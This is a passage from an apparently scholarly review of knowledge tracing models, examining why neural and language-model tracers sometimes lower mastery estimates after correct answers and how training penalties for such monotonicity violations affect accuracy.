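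Hooshyar and colleagues also followed one test student through 45 answers, tracking each model's estimates for every skill. They marked nine wrong-way updates for DKT, most of them small, and 19 for the fine-tuned language model. The clearest failure came at steps 28 to 30, when the student correctly answered three questions in a row on multiplying and dividing integers. The language model's estimate rose above 85% after the first answer, dropped to 50% after the second, and recovered to 85% after the third.

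This drop is hard to defend. The three questions were on the same skill and came one after another, so neither other topics nor a long gap can explain it. A little forgetting per step might justify a small dip from a high estimate, but not a fall to 50%. Such failures do occur in real records, but this is a single student whom the researchers chose as an illustration, so the case can't establish how common they are.

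The student's record also fits poorly with DKT's overall rate. Nine wrong-way updates in 45 steps would be a rate of about 0.20 for DKT, half its average of 0.406. The language model's 19 would be a rate of 0.42, close to its average of 0.453. The student may have been an easy case for DKT, or the researchers may have read the estimates immediately after each answer for this student but used the predictions made before each attempt for the overall rates.

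### What an inconsistency rate of 0.41 means

A model whose estimates move at random scores about 0.5, so DKT's 0.406 is closer to chance than to 0. A model that raised its estimate after every answer, right or wrong, would score almost exactly the same as DKT, because it would be inconsistent whenever a student answered wrong, and students in the test set got 41% of the questions wrong.

DKT does not behave this way. In the single-student case, its estimate for the Pythagorean theorem rose after each correct answer and dipped after the one mistake. But the overall rate can't distinguish a model that usually reacts sensibly from one that ignores mistakes, whereas separate rates for right and wrong answers could, as with edit tests. The problem is worse when students do well. In the Estonian data used by *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing*, only a quarter of the test answers were wrong, so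 a model that always raised its estimate would score about 0.25, better than any model in that study.

Some inconsistencies are correct predictions, as in the earlier example of a weak student who had probably learned from a mistake. Hooshyar and colleagues compared only DKT and Llama. They could also have run Bayesian Knowledge Tracing on the same students to estimate how many inconsistencies a model with sensible parameters produces.

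Forgetting between attempts can also look like a monotonicity violation. Suppose a right answer on decimals raises the prediction for decimals from 0.60 to 0.66. The student then spends a week on geometry, and by the next decimals question the prediction has fallen to 0.59. Comparing the predictions before each attempt shows a drop from 0.60 to 0.59, even though the prediction rose after the right answer and its later fall was a reasonable allowance for forgetting. Because DKT estimates every skill after every answer, a researcher can avoid this problem by comparing the estimates for decimals just before and just after the decimals answer.

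These problems make the rate hard to compare with the results of edit tests. In the 2021 tests by Kim and colleagues, DKT passed 73% of insertion checks, while the DKT model's predictions here moved in the right direction on only 59% of steps. The difference might come from the data or the networks, but the step comparison also includes the effects of everything that happened between attempts.

Volatility is even harder to judge because it has no ideal value. A model that never changes its estimate has a volatility of 0 and is useless. In the first worked example of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, one correct answer justifiably raised the prediction by more than 0.23, about twice DKT's average change. The untuned language model had almost the same volatility as DKT, but its updates went in random directions. High volatility is a reason to look at individual changes. Whether they are faults depends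 on what caused them.

If the researchers calculated volatility from next-answer predictions, some of the fine-tuned language model's large swings may have been sensible adjustments to question difficulty. Its prompt included the number of the next quiz, so it could have learned during fine-tuning which quizzes are hard. DKT received only the skill, so it could not distinguish an easy question from a hard one on the same topic.

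### When the next question is harder

Difficulty changes especially quickly in conversation, because a tutor may break a problem into easy parts and then return to harder ones. *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) studies online chats in which students asked a tutor for help with a math question. It treats each tutor turn that tested the student as a question, and the student's reply as a right or wrong answer.

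LLMKT, an existing tracer based on a language model, uses its predicted chance of success as its estimate of mastery. For each of the three most frequent skills, the researchers averaged LLMKT's estimates at the skill's first occurrence in a dialogue, its second, and so on. The averages oscillated and sometimes fell despite repeated practice, which the researchers took as a sign that the estimates were unstable.

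Their own model separates ability from difficulty. It uses Llama 3.1 8B to rate the student as good or bad and the tutor's next question as hard or easy. It converts the scores for each pair of words into an ability θ and a difficulty d, and predicts success with probability

σ(α(θ − d)),

where α is a number learned in training. With α = 1, suppose the student's ability rises from 1.0 to 1.2 after a right answer, but the tutor's next question is harder, so d rises from 0.5 to 1.0. The predicted chance of success falls from 0.62 to 0.55. An inconsistency rate based on predicted success would count this as an error even though the estimate of ability moved the right way.

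On the same three skills, estimated ability rose steadily, and dips in predicted success often coincided with harder questions. The difficulty estimates had some basis in the data, since a skill's estimated difficulty correlated at 0.37 with its share of wrong answers.

The researchers report averages, not an inconsistency rate, so these results don't show how often LLMKT broke monotonicity. Dialogues that return to a skill a fourth or fifth time may mostly be ones where the student is still stuck. In that case, the average could fall even if LLMKT raised its estimate after every right answer.

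The steady rise in estimated ability is also weaker evidence than it looks. Adding the same amount to ability (θ) and difficulty (d) leaves every prediction unchanged. The model estimates difficulty from everything it uses to estimate ability, plus the tutor's next question, so a rise in ability over a dialogue can always be offset by an equal rise in difficulty. We therefore can't tell from the students' answers whether ability really grew. The trend may come partly from how the language model represents words such as "good" and "hard".

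In one of the dialogues, a student answered five of the tutor's questions about a bar model, a diagram that represents fractions as boxes, and got four of them wrong. But the student's estimated ability rose at every step, from 0.22 to 0.63. Three of the four rises followed a wrong answer, so the inconsistency rate would be 0.75. Huang and colleagues interpret the rise as the student learning gradually with the tutor's help. This is possible, since tutors explain things after mistakes, but the student's last answer was still wrong, and an estimate that rose with each turn regardless of the answers would look the same. A better check would be to give the student a similar question at the end, without help.

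### Stronger language models

Separating ability from difficulty barely changed accuracy. On these dialogues, the new model's AUC was 0.653, compared with 0.649 for LLMKT and 0.547 for DKT, which received only tags and results. The language models could read the conversation, whereas Llama 3 8B in the ASSISTments comparison had no question text, so DKT may have won there because the prompt contained so little information.

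Question text can make a large difference after fine-tuning. In *Next Token Knowledge Tracing*, Norris, Gal and Bulathwela (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on answers from the mathematics platform Eedi. Its AUC was 0.903 with the full text of the questions and 0.771 with only question numbers, compared with 0.732 for DKT. But DKT's accuracy was only 63%, barely better than always predicting success, so the baseline may have been weak. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026), which also uses Eedi's data, found no such advantage over DKT. Its DKT model was 71.8% accurate, and its fine-tuned Llama 1B was 71.0%.

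Without fine-tuning, larger models have mostly predicted poorly, even with question text. In the same study, GPT-4o mini was 58.6% accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was 66.5% accurate, the same as a simple baseline that used each question's average success rate. In *FoundationalASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. The best model was only five percentage points more accurate than always predicting success, which was 51.3% accurate on their test set.

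Part of the problem is that the models overestimate students. In that test, Llama 3.3 70B correctly predicted 85% of the right answers but only 13% of the wrong ones. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) also found that language models overestimated students' success on individual steps. However, overestimating students is a different fault from updating in the wrong direction, because a model that gives a struggling student a 0.90 chance of answering correctly could still lower its prediction after every mistake.

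*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (Karbasi, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, on ten students from the 2009 ASSISTments data. o3's AUC was 0.61 on 338 predictions, which are too few for a firm comparison. GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.63 and 0.64 on two other ASSISTments datasets. Newer models are now far better than all of these models, so the results are weak evidence of what the best language models can do today.

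Extra information in the prompt can raise accuracy without fine-tuning, but it may also introduce violations. *MERIT* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models annotated examples of similar students, labels for question difficulty and an explicit rule. On the 2009 ASSISTments data, this raised GPT-4o's AUC from 0.61 to 0.82, above DKT's 0.75. Under the rule, the model must keep the predicted chance of success below a threshold when a student's last few answers are all right and the next question is hard. If one of those answers were wrong, the limit would not apply and the prediction could be higher, so a model that follows the rule can penalise a student for a correct answer. Removing the rule lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's AUC from 0.82 to 0.70, so a developer who looked only at AUC would keep it.

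None of these studies of larger models measured the direction of updates, and no published test appears to have done so for any language model stronger than Llama 3 8B. It is therefore unknown whether current models make fewer wrong-way updates, or whether question text helps with direction as much as it can with accuracy. Researchers could test this by having a model predict a student's answer to the same unseen question immediately before and after each answer the student gives on that skill. Keeping the question fixed would rule out changes in difficulty, and the short gap between predictions would leave little time for forgetting.

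## Why trained networks break the ordering

A failed edit test looks the same whether the network has learned too little, combines its evidence badly or has picked up a real pattern in the data. The remedy depends on the cause. Extra training data can help a network that has learned too little, but it won't change the arithmetic a network uses to combine past answers.

### Predictions that training never checks

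In the 2009 ASSISTments data, which has 110 skills, DKT makes 110 predictions after every answer, but its training loss scores only the one for the skill that comes next. Yeung and Yeung blame this loss for the rise they saw in the prediction for ordering decimals after a student got a decimals question wrong. Suppose many students who make that mistake go straight on to ordering fractions and get that wrong too. Training on their records lowers the network's prediction for fractions after a mistake on decimals, but gives it no information about what to predict for decimals.

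The network might instead have discovered that decimals are a prerequisite for fractions. To check, Yeung and Yeung counted how often students succeeded when one skill directly followed the other. Students got the fractions question right 91% of the time after a success on decimals and 18% of the time after a failure. In the opposite order, the figures were 95% and 20%. They concluded that students probably learn the two skills together. But these counts don't show that the loss is the cause. That depends on how often one decimals question followed another, because in those cases the loss does score the prediction that moved the wrong way.

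All 110 predictions come from the same summary of the history, so the unscored ones are linked to the scored one, but sometimes only weakly. In *Extracting Causal Relations in Deep Knowledge Tracing*, Hong, Karbasi and Pottie gave DKT an artificial student who had correctly answered one question on adding and subtracting decimals. The network's highest predictions for other skills were all in geometry, at about 0.67. After three correct answers in a row, the top three changed to ordering integers, multiplying and dividing integers, and adding whole numbers. The early geometry predictions look odd but might only reflect that the students who reach geometry tend to be strong.

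SAKT and SAINT take the next question as an input and make a single prediction, so they have no unscored outputs. But their training still covers only the question that came next in each student's history, and it leaves out almost every possible history. With 110 skills and two possible results, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible histories of ten answers, so editing a history will often produce one that no student in the data had.

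This cause has the best experimental support. Pan and Tezuka's pre-training changed only the histories that DKT learned from, and ten rounds of it roughly halved the number of inverted labels on Statics. Lee and colleagues trained a network with a penalty for predictions that fall after an inserted correct answer. In the example they plotted, its predictions rose after the insertion, unlike those of ordinary DKT. So the same kind of network can behave better when its training includes more of the relevant comparisons. But a strong enough penalty could also hide a fault in the network's design, so these results don't prove that missing supervision caused the original violations.

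### Averages that fall when a success is added

An attention network summarises a history as a weighted average, and an average falls when we add something below it. Suppose a correct answer to a hard question has a value of 0.9 and a correct answer to an easy one has a value of 0.6. With only the hard question in the history, the summary is 0.9. Adding the easy question with equal weight lowers it to 0.75, even though the student has now shown more. If the other events keep their relative weights, a new event with value v and weight w changes a summary s to

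s + w(v − s),

so any success worth less than the current summary lowers it. Deleting a mistake can also lower the summary, if the mistake was on a hard question and counted against the student less than the others did.

Flips are less likely than insertions to break the ordering. If the attention weights depend only on the questions, changing a wrong answer to a right one raises one value without changing any weight, so the weighted average rises. In SAKT the weights also depend on the answers, so a flip can still lower the average. This fits the 2021 tests by Kim and colleagues, in which SAKT and SAINT passed far more flip tests than insertion tests.

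Real networks do more than average single numbers, since their values are vectors and further layers transform the result. A pure average would be the same after one correct answer as after fifty identical ones. SAKT, however, separated students who always succeeded from those who always failed better at the 50th attempt than at the 5th. Its position codes may let it count attempts.

In *Tracing Knowledge Instead of Patterns*, Yin, Dai and colleagues object that a weighted sum treats repeated work on a skill like a single attempt. Their network, DTransformer, divides each attention weight by the largest one. In the example above, both weights become 1, and the summary rises from 0.9 to 1.5. But if the easy question has four times the weight of the hard one, the weights become 1 and 0.25, and the summary still falls, to 0.825.

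The rescaling may also have less effect than this example suggests. In the paper's formula for the layer, the next step normalises the vector, which removes its overall size. In a layer with one attention head (one set of weights), this would cancel the rescaling completely. With several heads, the rescaling changes only their relative sizes. DTransformer was more accurate than six earlier networks on most measures, but Yin and colleagues didn't test it without the rescaling or measure monotonicity violations, so there is no direct evidence that the rescaling prevents them.

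### Gates that shrink a good record

Recurrent networks can lose favourable evidence in a different way. The LSTM version of DKT keeps a memory c, which it updates after each answer:

cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ c̃ₜ.

Here c̃ₜ is the new information, the forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old memory remains, and the input gate iₜ sets how much of the new information enters. Both gates are between 0 and 1 and depend on the new answer.

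Suppose one memory entry is 2.0, and raising it raises the prediction. A correct answer adds 0.3 but sets the forget gate to 0.8, so the entry falls to 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.3 = 1.9. A wrong answer to the same question might subtract 0.05 and set the gate to 0.99, giving 1.93. Even flipping the answer from wrong to correct would then lower the prediction, which violates monotonicity.

With these numbers, a long run of correct answers moves the entry toward 1.5 whether it starts above or below that value, so a correct answer lowers the entry only when it is above 1.5. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing with forgetting has a similar ceiling. Such a ceiling could help explain why DKT's average prediction for students who always succeeded sometimes levelled off well below 1.

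A recurrent network can also produce this result without gates. In the simpler version of DKT, a negative weight can turn a high value in the old summary into a low value in the new one. No published test appears to have compared violation rates with and without gates.

The closest evidence comes from an analysis of DKT's volatility using a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states as it reads each input. According to *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing*, Wang and colleagues used this method in 2023 and attributed the volatility to the model's structure. In an early version of the analysis, the automaton accepted answers that had a positive effect on the final prediction and rejected the rest. Longer histories had a larger share of rejected answers and less accurate predictions, which the researchers took as a sign that DKT can't handle long inputs.

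This is only a correlation, and students with long records may differ from others in many ways. A rejected answer isn't necessarily a violation, because wrong answers should usually lower the prediction. The researchers proposed replacing recurrence with attention, but in the 2021 edit tests, the two attention networks passed fewer insertion tests than DKT.

### Shifted positions and full windows

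SAKT and SAINT may also have failed more insertion tests than flip tests because an insertion shifts positions, but the 2021 results don't separate this effect from the averaging problem. A tester could do so by inserting a blank event that the attention weights ignore, which would shift positions without changing the average. Giving an inserted answer the same position code as its neighbour would change the average without shifting positions.

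Limits on input length can cause violations even if the network has learned nothing wrong. *Do We Fully Understand Students' Knowledge States?* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2023) splits any history longer than 200 answers into separate blocks. Inserting two correct answers near the start of a student's first block moves the 200th answer to second place in the next block, where the network predicts it from one earlier answer instead of 199. For a strong student, the prediction could easily fall from 0.9 to close to the question's average. Students in the paper's 2017 ASSISTments data averaged 552 answers, so most long records would have several such boundaries.

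A sliding window has a similar problem. Suppose a model reads only the last 20 answers, and the oldest is a correct answer on fractions. Inserting a correct answer on geometry pushes the fractions answer out of the window, so the prediction for fractions can fall. This can happen even in a simple regression that counts right and wrong answers on each skill and gives every count a weight with the expected sign.

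Saputra tested regressions of this kind in an audit from November 2026. Many earlier comparisons were between a recurrent network given a student's whole record and a regression given only the success and failure counts for one skill. If the network predicted better, the reason could be its design or the extra history. Saputra therefore gave every model the same window, either the last answer or the last 20, and scored them on the same 20,592 answers from 582 students in the 2015 ASSISTments data.

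One regression used counts of right and wrong answers within the window. Another also accounted for the order of events by adding the most recent result, the latest result on the skill, and the time since that latest result on the skill. The network was a GRU, which is similar to an LSTM but simpler.

| Model | Mean squared error, last answer | Mean squared error, last 20 answers | AUC, last 20 answers |
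|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on counts | 0.1779 | 0.1767 | 0.691 |
| Regression on counts and order | 0.1779 | 0.1739 | 0.705 |
| GRU | 0.1800 | 0.1751 | 0.699 |

With 20 answers, the GRU beat the regression on counts but narrowly lost to the one that included order. Part of the usual advantage of recurrent networks may therefore come from using the order of answers, which a regression can also do. Saputra cautions that the audit doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the models still differ in their features and number of parameters. It also used only one random initialisation of the GRU and didn't test monotonicity. But an edit test with the same design would show whether a network violates monotonicity more often than a regression given exactly the same answers.

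### Shortcuts from the question alone

A model can predict quite well without looking at the student's history. For each question, Cui and colleagues predicted whichever result was more common in the training data. This reached an AUC of 0.68 on both the 2009 and 2017 ASSISTments data and 0.70 on a sample of EdNet. They then resampled the test data so that every question had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The average AUC of DKT and two other networks fell by 9.5% on the 2009 data, 9.0% on the 2017 data and 15.8% on EdNet, where DKT's AUC dropped to 0.53.

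The researchers conclude that the networks succeed largely by memorising how often students get each question right, and don't capture what students know. The test can't establish this, because balancing the answers would also hurt a perfect forecaster. Suppose strong students have a 0.95 chance of getting an easy question right and a 0.35 chance on a hard one, while weak students have chances of 0.85 and 0.15. If equal numbers of both groups answer both questions, a forecaster who knows these chances has an AUC of 0.87. In the balanced data, the same forecaster's AUC falls to 0.57, because the easy question still gets higher predictions but no longer has more right answers.

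A model that takes this shortcut and looks only at the next question also never violates monotonicity, because its prediction stays the same after any edit to the history. The shortcut may still cause violations indirectly. When the question explains most of the result, getting the small effect of a past answer wrong adds little to the training loss, so noise may determine the direction the model learns for that effect.

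To reduce the bias, Cui and colleagues give the network an extra branch whose only input is the question. When making a prediction, their method, CORE, subtracts an estimate of the question's own effect. CORE raised DKT's AUC on the balanced 2009 data from 0.63 to 0.69, but nearly three quarters of the gain remained when they left out the subtraction.

The subtraction can't fix monotonicity violations either. The amount subtracted for a given later question doesn't change when the history is edited, so the score moves in the same direction with or without the subtraction. The extra branches might still affect violations by changing what the network learns, but Cui and colleagues measured only accuracy.

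Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Knowledge Tracing for Alleviating Cognitive Bias*, found a related pattern in DKT. On skills with high success rates, its average prediction was often above 0.5 even for incorrect answers, and on some hard skills it was below 0.5 even for correct ones. An accurate model would often show the same pattern, because it can't predict every slip or lucky guess. The finding concerns how high the predictions are and is little evidence of whether they move in the right direction.

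The questions in a student's history could cause violations more directly. *Debiased Cognitive Diagnosis* notes that students answer exercises selectively, so the gaps in their records aren't random. A network can learn the selection effect described earlier and accurately lower its predictions after a student correctly answers a review question given mostly to weak students.

Reliance on recent streaks, which the Khan Academy order test revealed, is less of a concern here, because it doesn't by itself violate monotonicity.

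### Whether more data would help

More data should reduce violations caused by noise, but the evidence that it reduces violations overall is mixed. On EdNet, insertion pass rates first rose and then fell as the dataset grew.

Data from more students would still cover only a tiny fraction of the possible histories. It also wouldn't change how a window works, though a network might learn from it to compensate for the effects of averaging or gates. If the choice of questions depends on something outside the record, more data should help the network learn that dependence more accurately, which could make the resulting violations more consistent.

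Building in knowledge about learning may work better than adding data. The main model in *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* adds rules about mastery to DKT. It had lower inconsistency rates than the versions without rules at every history length tested, and its AUC exceeded 0.80 with 10% of the training data.

The most direct experiments on the causes of violations so far have changed the training signal. Averaging, gates and position codes remain plausible causes, but nobody appears to have isolated them. The window effect needs less proof because it follows from the input available to the model, but it is unknown what share of real violations it causes.

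### Separating overfitting from selection

A simulation with two versions of the same course could distinguish a network that has fitted noise from one that has accurately learned which students get which questions. In the first version, students are chosen at random to get an easy review question. In the second, a teacher gives it mostly to weak students, at the same rates as in the earlier hypothetical class.

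With the success rates from that class, the correct response to an inserted success is known in both versions. It should raise the prediction for the test question from 0.70 to 0.72 when chance assigns the review question, and lower it from 0.83 to 0.55 when the teacher does. The researcher would train the same network on both versions with, for example, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 students, and repeat each run with ten random initialisations. The likely cause of a fall in the prediction would then depend on the pattern of results:

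| Likely cause | Assigned by chance | Assigned by the teacher | With more students | Across initialisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | some falls | errors around the correct fall | errors shrink | varies |
| Accurate learning of selection | no fall | a fall | approaches 0.28 | similar |
| Network design | some falls | errors around the correct fall | errors may persist | often similar |

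The full simulation would need longer histories and several skills, since a record with one answer gives a network almost nothing to average or forget. The researcher could also vary how strongly the teacher favours weak students, as Zhou and colleagues did when they built three datasets with different strengths of bias. If selection causes the fall, it should grow with the teacher's preference, but there is no reason to expect this if the cause is overfitting.

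A real tutor could run a similar comparison by assigning some questions at random, then training one network on those records and another on an equal number of ordinary ones. If a drop appears consistently with the ordinary records but not with the random ones, selection is the likely cause. If it appears with both, selection can't fully explain it, but the researcher would still have to rule out forgetting and relationships between skills before attributing the drop to the network.

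## Penalising violations during training

A developer can train a network to break the ordering less often without knowing why the network breaks it. Developers usually add a regulariser, a term in the training loss that grows when a prediction moves in the wrong direction. Lee and colleagues did this for knowledge tracing in 2021, and their study is still the main evidence on how well it works. The underlying idea dates from the early 1990s.

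### Learning from hints

In *A Method for Learning from Hints*, Abu-Mostafa (1992) proposed training a model on hints as well as on examples of the target function's values. A hint is a known fact about that function, such as that the output stays the same when an image shifts sideways, or that the output never falls when a certain input rises.

To use a hint, the trainer turns it into examples. For monotonicity, an example is a pair of inputs x and x′ for which the trainer knows that f(x) ≤ f(x′). If the model's current function g puts the pair in the right order, the error is zero. Otherwise it is

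(g(x) − g(x′))².

The average of this error over many sampled pairs measures how badly the model violates the hint. Training minimises a weighted sum of this average and the ordinary error on the data. Abu-Mostafa warned that the result usually depends heavily on the weights.

A hint must by definition be true of the target function, so a perfect model incurs no penalty from it. Monotonicity over student histories doesn't always meet this condition. In the earlier example of a review question given mostly to weak students, inserting a right answer lowered the accurate prediction, so a monotonicity penalty would penalise a perfect model for that drop.

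Sill and Abu-Mostafa (1996), in *Monotonicity Hints*, reported the first practical applications of the monotonicity hint. In one, a small network used six numerical features to predict which of 666 credit card applicants would default. For each feature, the researchers generated 500 pairs of invented applicants who differed only in that feature, and penalised the network when it ordered a pair wrongly. They didn't know what the features meant, so they took the expected directions from a linear model fitted to the same data.

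Over 200 random splits, the penalised network misclassified an average of 21.8% of test applicants. The same network without the penalty misclassified 24.6%, or 23.4% when the researchers stopped training early to limit overfitting. The average squared error for violations on held-out pairs fell from 0.0051 to 0.00002. In ordinary training, violations had grown as the network overfitted.

Sill and Abu-Mostafa cautioned that a penalty can improve accuracy even if the true function is not entirely monotonic, because a simpler model may learn more reliably from a small, noisy dataset. A knowledge tracing network might likewise predict better with a penalty even if monotonicity does not hold for some students.

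### One training step

In knowledge tracing, the pair of inputs is a student's real history and an edited copy. For the penalty on correct insertions, Lee and colleagues first choose a share α of the history's length and insert that many right answers at random places, each to a question drawn at random from the whole pool. They run the network on both histories and match each original question t to its new position σ(t), as in an edit test. The penalty is the average, over all the original questions, of

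max(0, pₜ − p′_σ(t)),

where p is the prediction before the insertion and p′ the prediction after it.

Suppose the predictions for three questions are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.55 before the insertion and 0.65, 0.66 and 0.55 after it. The first rises and the third stays the same, so neither adds to the penalty. The second falls by 0.04, so the penalty is 0.04/3, or about 0.013. The rise on the first question does not offset the fall on the second.

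Training can shrink this penalty by raising the 0.66 or by lowering the 0.70, and the gradient is equally strong for both. Only the ordinary prediction loss keeps the 0.70 in line with what students did. A network that ignored the history entirely would incur no penalty. Because Lee and colleagues don't square the difference, a drop of 0.001 produces as strong a gradient as a drop of 0.2, which should help to remove the many tiny violations that lower a pass rate.

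The other edits have matching penalties:

| Edit | Movement penalised | Term averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers inserted | fall | max(0, p − p′) |
| Wrong answers inserted | rise | max(0, p′ − p) |
| Right answers deleted | rise | max(0, p′ − p) |
| Wrong answers deleted | fall | max(0, p − p′) |

For a deletion, the trainer drops each right answer (or each wrong one) with probability α and averages over the remaining questions. No penalty covers flips, although their ordering is the easiest to defend. A model that obeyed the other rules on every history would also satisfy the rule for flips, but training covers only a sample of histories.

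The edits are also large. Lee and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for α, and on two of their datasets the network took up to 200 answers as input. With α at 0.5, the edited copy of a 200-answer history has 100 extra correct answers. A network could raise its predictions after 100 extra correct answers and still lower them after one, so a low penalty in training doesn't guarantee a good score on single insertions.

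The total loss is

L = L_ori + Σ (λ_aug L_aug + λ_reg L_reg),

where the sum runs over the kinds of edit in use. L_ori is the ordinary prediction loss on the real history. L_aug is the same loss on the edited history, which still has the student's real answers as its targets and leaves out any inserted ones. L_reg is the penalty. The researchers tried 0 and 1 for λ_aug, and 1, 10, 50 and 100 for λ_reg. At a weight of 100, the penalty in the example adds 1.33 to the loss, about twice what the ordinary loss charges per answer for always predicting 0.5. At a weight of 1, it adds very little.

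Lee and colleagues also used a fifth edit, replacement, which swaps some past questions for others that share a skill and keeps the student's answers the same. The penalty is the squared change in the predictions for the questions that were not swapped, so rises and falls count equally. Replacement therefore trains the network to be consistent across similar questions rather than to respect the ordering, but it accounts for much of the reported improvement.

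### Accuracy with and without the penalties

The researchers trained DKT, DKVMN and SAINT. DKVMN stores its estimate of the student's state in a separate memory slot for each learned concept. The table gives AUC in per cent, averaged over five runs, for DKT, DKVMN and SAINT in that order.

| Dataset | No penalty | Insertion and deletion | Replacement as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2015 | 72.01 / 71.21 / 72.13 | 72.46 / 72.00 / 72.78 | 72.39 / 72.23 / 72.81 |
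| ASSISTments Challenge | 74.40 / 74.46 / 77.01 | 75.98 / 75.06 / 78.02 | 79.07 / 78.21 / 80.18 |
| Statics2011 | 86.43 / 84.89 / 85.82 | 87.18 / 85.65 / 86.53 | 87.27 / 87.17 / 87.56 |
| EdNet-KT1 (sample) | 72.75 / 73.58 / 74.78 | 74.04 / 73.94 / 75.32 | 74.28 / 74.16 / 75.26 |

The paper's headline 6.3% gain in AUC is the relative increase for DKT on the Challenge data, from 74.40 to 79.07. Most of it comes from replacement, which has nothing to do with monotonicity and reaches 78.85 alone. Adding a monotonicity penalty to replacement contributed about 0.2 points. Insertion and deletion alone reach 75.98, a relative gain of 2.1%.

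Across all twelve combinations of network and dataset, the insertion and deletion penalties raised AUC by 0.4 to 1.6 points, with an average of 0.8. Most of these gains are several times the variation between runs. They may be slightly too high, because Lee and colleagues report the best result among the settings they tried but did no such search for the ordinary networks.

The heading "insertion and deletion" is also misleading. According to the settings in the appendix to Lee and colleagues' paper, eleven of the twelve results in that column come from a single penalty. Only three of the twelve used a penalty for a fall after a correct insertion, the violation that motivated the work. DKT's result on Statics in the last column used replacement and no monotonicity penalty. None of these networks was trained on all four rules at once, so we can't tell from these results how accurate a network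 would be if it had to respect the whole ordering.

### Penalties compared with extra data

Edited histories are also extra training data, which might improve a network even without a penalty. To check, Lee and colleagues trained DKT on the edited histories with only the ordinary prediction loss. This raised AUC by an average of 0.13 points across the four kinds of insertion and deletion and the four datasets, compared with 0.74 when they included the penalty. On the Challenge data, for example, correct insertions gave an AUC of 74.61 without the penalty and 75.98 with it. Most of the improvement therefore came from the penalty's comparison of the two histories rather than from the additional data.

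The gains were larger when data was scarce. With a quarter of the Challenge training set, the penalties raised DKT's AUC from 69.68 to 75.44, higher than ordinary DKT achieved with the whole set. In the researchers' plots, ordinary DKT's accuracy on validation data soon peaked and declined, and the penalties reduced this overfitting. That agrees with the results on credit card applicants. But the small-data experiment combined the monotonicity penalties with replacement, which probably accounted for most of the improvement on this dataset.

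On the Challenge data, swapping in questions from any skill gave almost the same AUC as swapping in questions on a shared skill (78.39 against 78.45), and the same was true on EdNet. Replacement may therefore work for a different reason from the one Lee and colleagues had in mind, which was that similar questions are interchangeable. On these datasets, the penalty may help mainly by making the network rely less on which questions a student answered and more on whether the answers were right. That improves AUC, but it could also encourage the fault that Yamkovenko and colleagues found in SAKT, whose predictions for ratios fell after mistakes on negative numbers.

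### Penalties in the wrong direction

If the gains come from teaching the network a true fact about students, teaching it the opposite should make its predictions worse. Lee and colleagues tested this by reversing each penalty so that, for example, DKT's loss increased when its predictions rose after a correct insertion. They used the same settings for both directions and left out the prediction loss on edited histories. Each cell below gives the AUC with the normal penalty, then with the reversed one.

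| Penalty on | ASSISTments 2015 | ASSISTments Challenge | Statics2011 | EdNet-KT1 (sample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.01 | 74.40 | 86.43 | 72.75 |
| Right answers inserted | 72.08 / 71.79 | 75.98 / 75.42 | 86.72 / 86.58 | 73.70 / 69.67 |
| Wrong answers inserted | 72.31 / 70.73 | 75.34 / 74.92 | 87.18 / 86.22 | 73.40 / 71.95 |
| Right answers deleted | 72.44 / 66.48 | 75.60 / 74.68 | 87.07 / 86.76 | 74.01 / 71.23 |
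| Wrong answers deleted | 72.26 / 67.34 | 74.77 / 73.91 | 86.68 / 86.58 | 73.71 / 69.99 |

The normal penalty did better than the reversed one in all 16 comparisons, so the penalty's direction matters. The largest loss was on ASSISTments 2015, where the reversed penalty on deleting right answers cut AUC from 72.01 to 66.48. On EdNet, DKT did worse with each of the four reversed penalties than with no penalty.

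On the Challenge data, by contrast, three of the four reversed penalties beat ordinary DKT. With correct insertions, the normal penalty gained 1.58 points and the reversed one gained 1.02, so a penalty that pushed predictions in the wrong direction still achieved nearly two thirds of the improvement. Three reversed penalties also beat ordinary DKT on Statics, but by no more than the variation between runs.

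A penalty in either direction might help by making the network less sensitive to individual answers, which would reduce overfitting. The reversed penalty discourages a rise after a correct insertion, while fitting the real data favours one, so the easiest compromise may be to react very little. But there is little evidence for this explanation. In a variant of replacement, the researchers swapped past questions for random ones, gave them random answers, and penalised any change in the other predictions. This also trains a network to react less, but AUC on the Challenge data was 74.27, no better than with no penalty. A more direct control would penalise any change after a correct insertion, up or down. If this raised AUC about as much as the reversed penalty did, reduced sensitivity would be the likely cause.

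The reversed result also means that a higher AUC is not evidence of fewer violations. On the Challenge data, a network trained to lower its predictions after extra successes had a higher AUC on real answers than one trained normally.

### How far the penalty restores the ordering

The direct evidence that the penalty restores the ordering is the plot mentioned earlier, which shows one student's predictions. Lee and colleagues don't give a violation rate across students for either ordinary DKT or the penalised version.

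They did measure this for replacement. On the Challenge data, for answers that DKT predicted correctly, the average squared change after replacing questions fell from 0.0103 to 0.0003 with the consistency penalty, so a typical change shrank from about ten percentage points to under two. Measuring violations after insertions would have taken little more work. Two of the same researchers, Seewoo Lee and Juneyoung Park, also worked on the 2021 edit tests by Kim and colleagues, but the pass rates published there are for standard networks.

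The choice of weights adds to the uncertainty because the researchers selected them for AUC. In several of the best runs, the monotonicity penalty had a weight of only 1. A developer who wanted few violations might need a much larger weight and have to accept a lower AUC. Nobody appears to have plotted violations against AUC for knowledge tracing.

No later study appears to have repeated the experiment either. *Survey of Loss Augmented Knowledge Tracing* (Shukurlu, 2025) reviews five methods that add terms to the loss. Four use contrastive learning, and the fifth is Yeung and Yeung's regulariser, which Lee and colleagues' best versions of DKT had beaten on all four datasets. The survey does not mention the monotonicity penalties.

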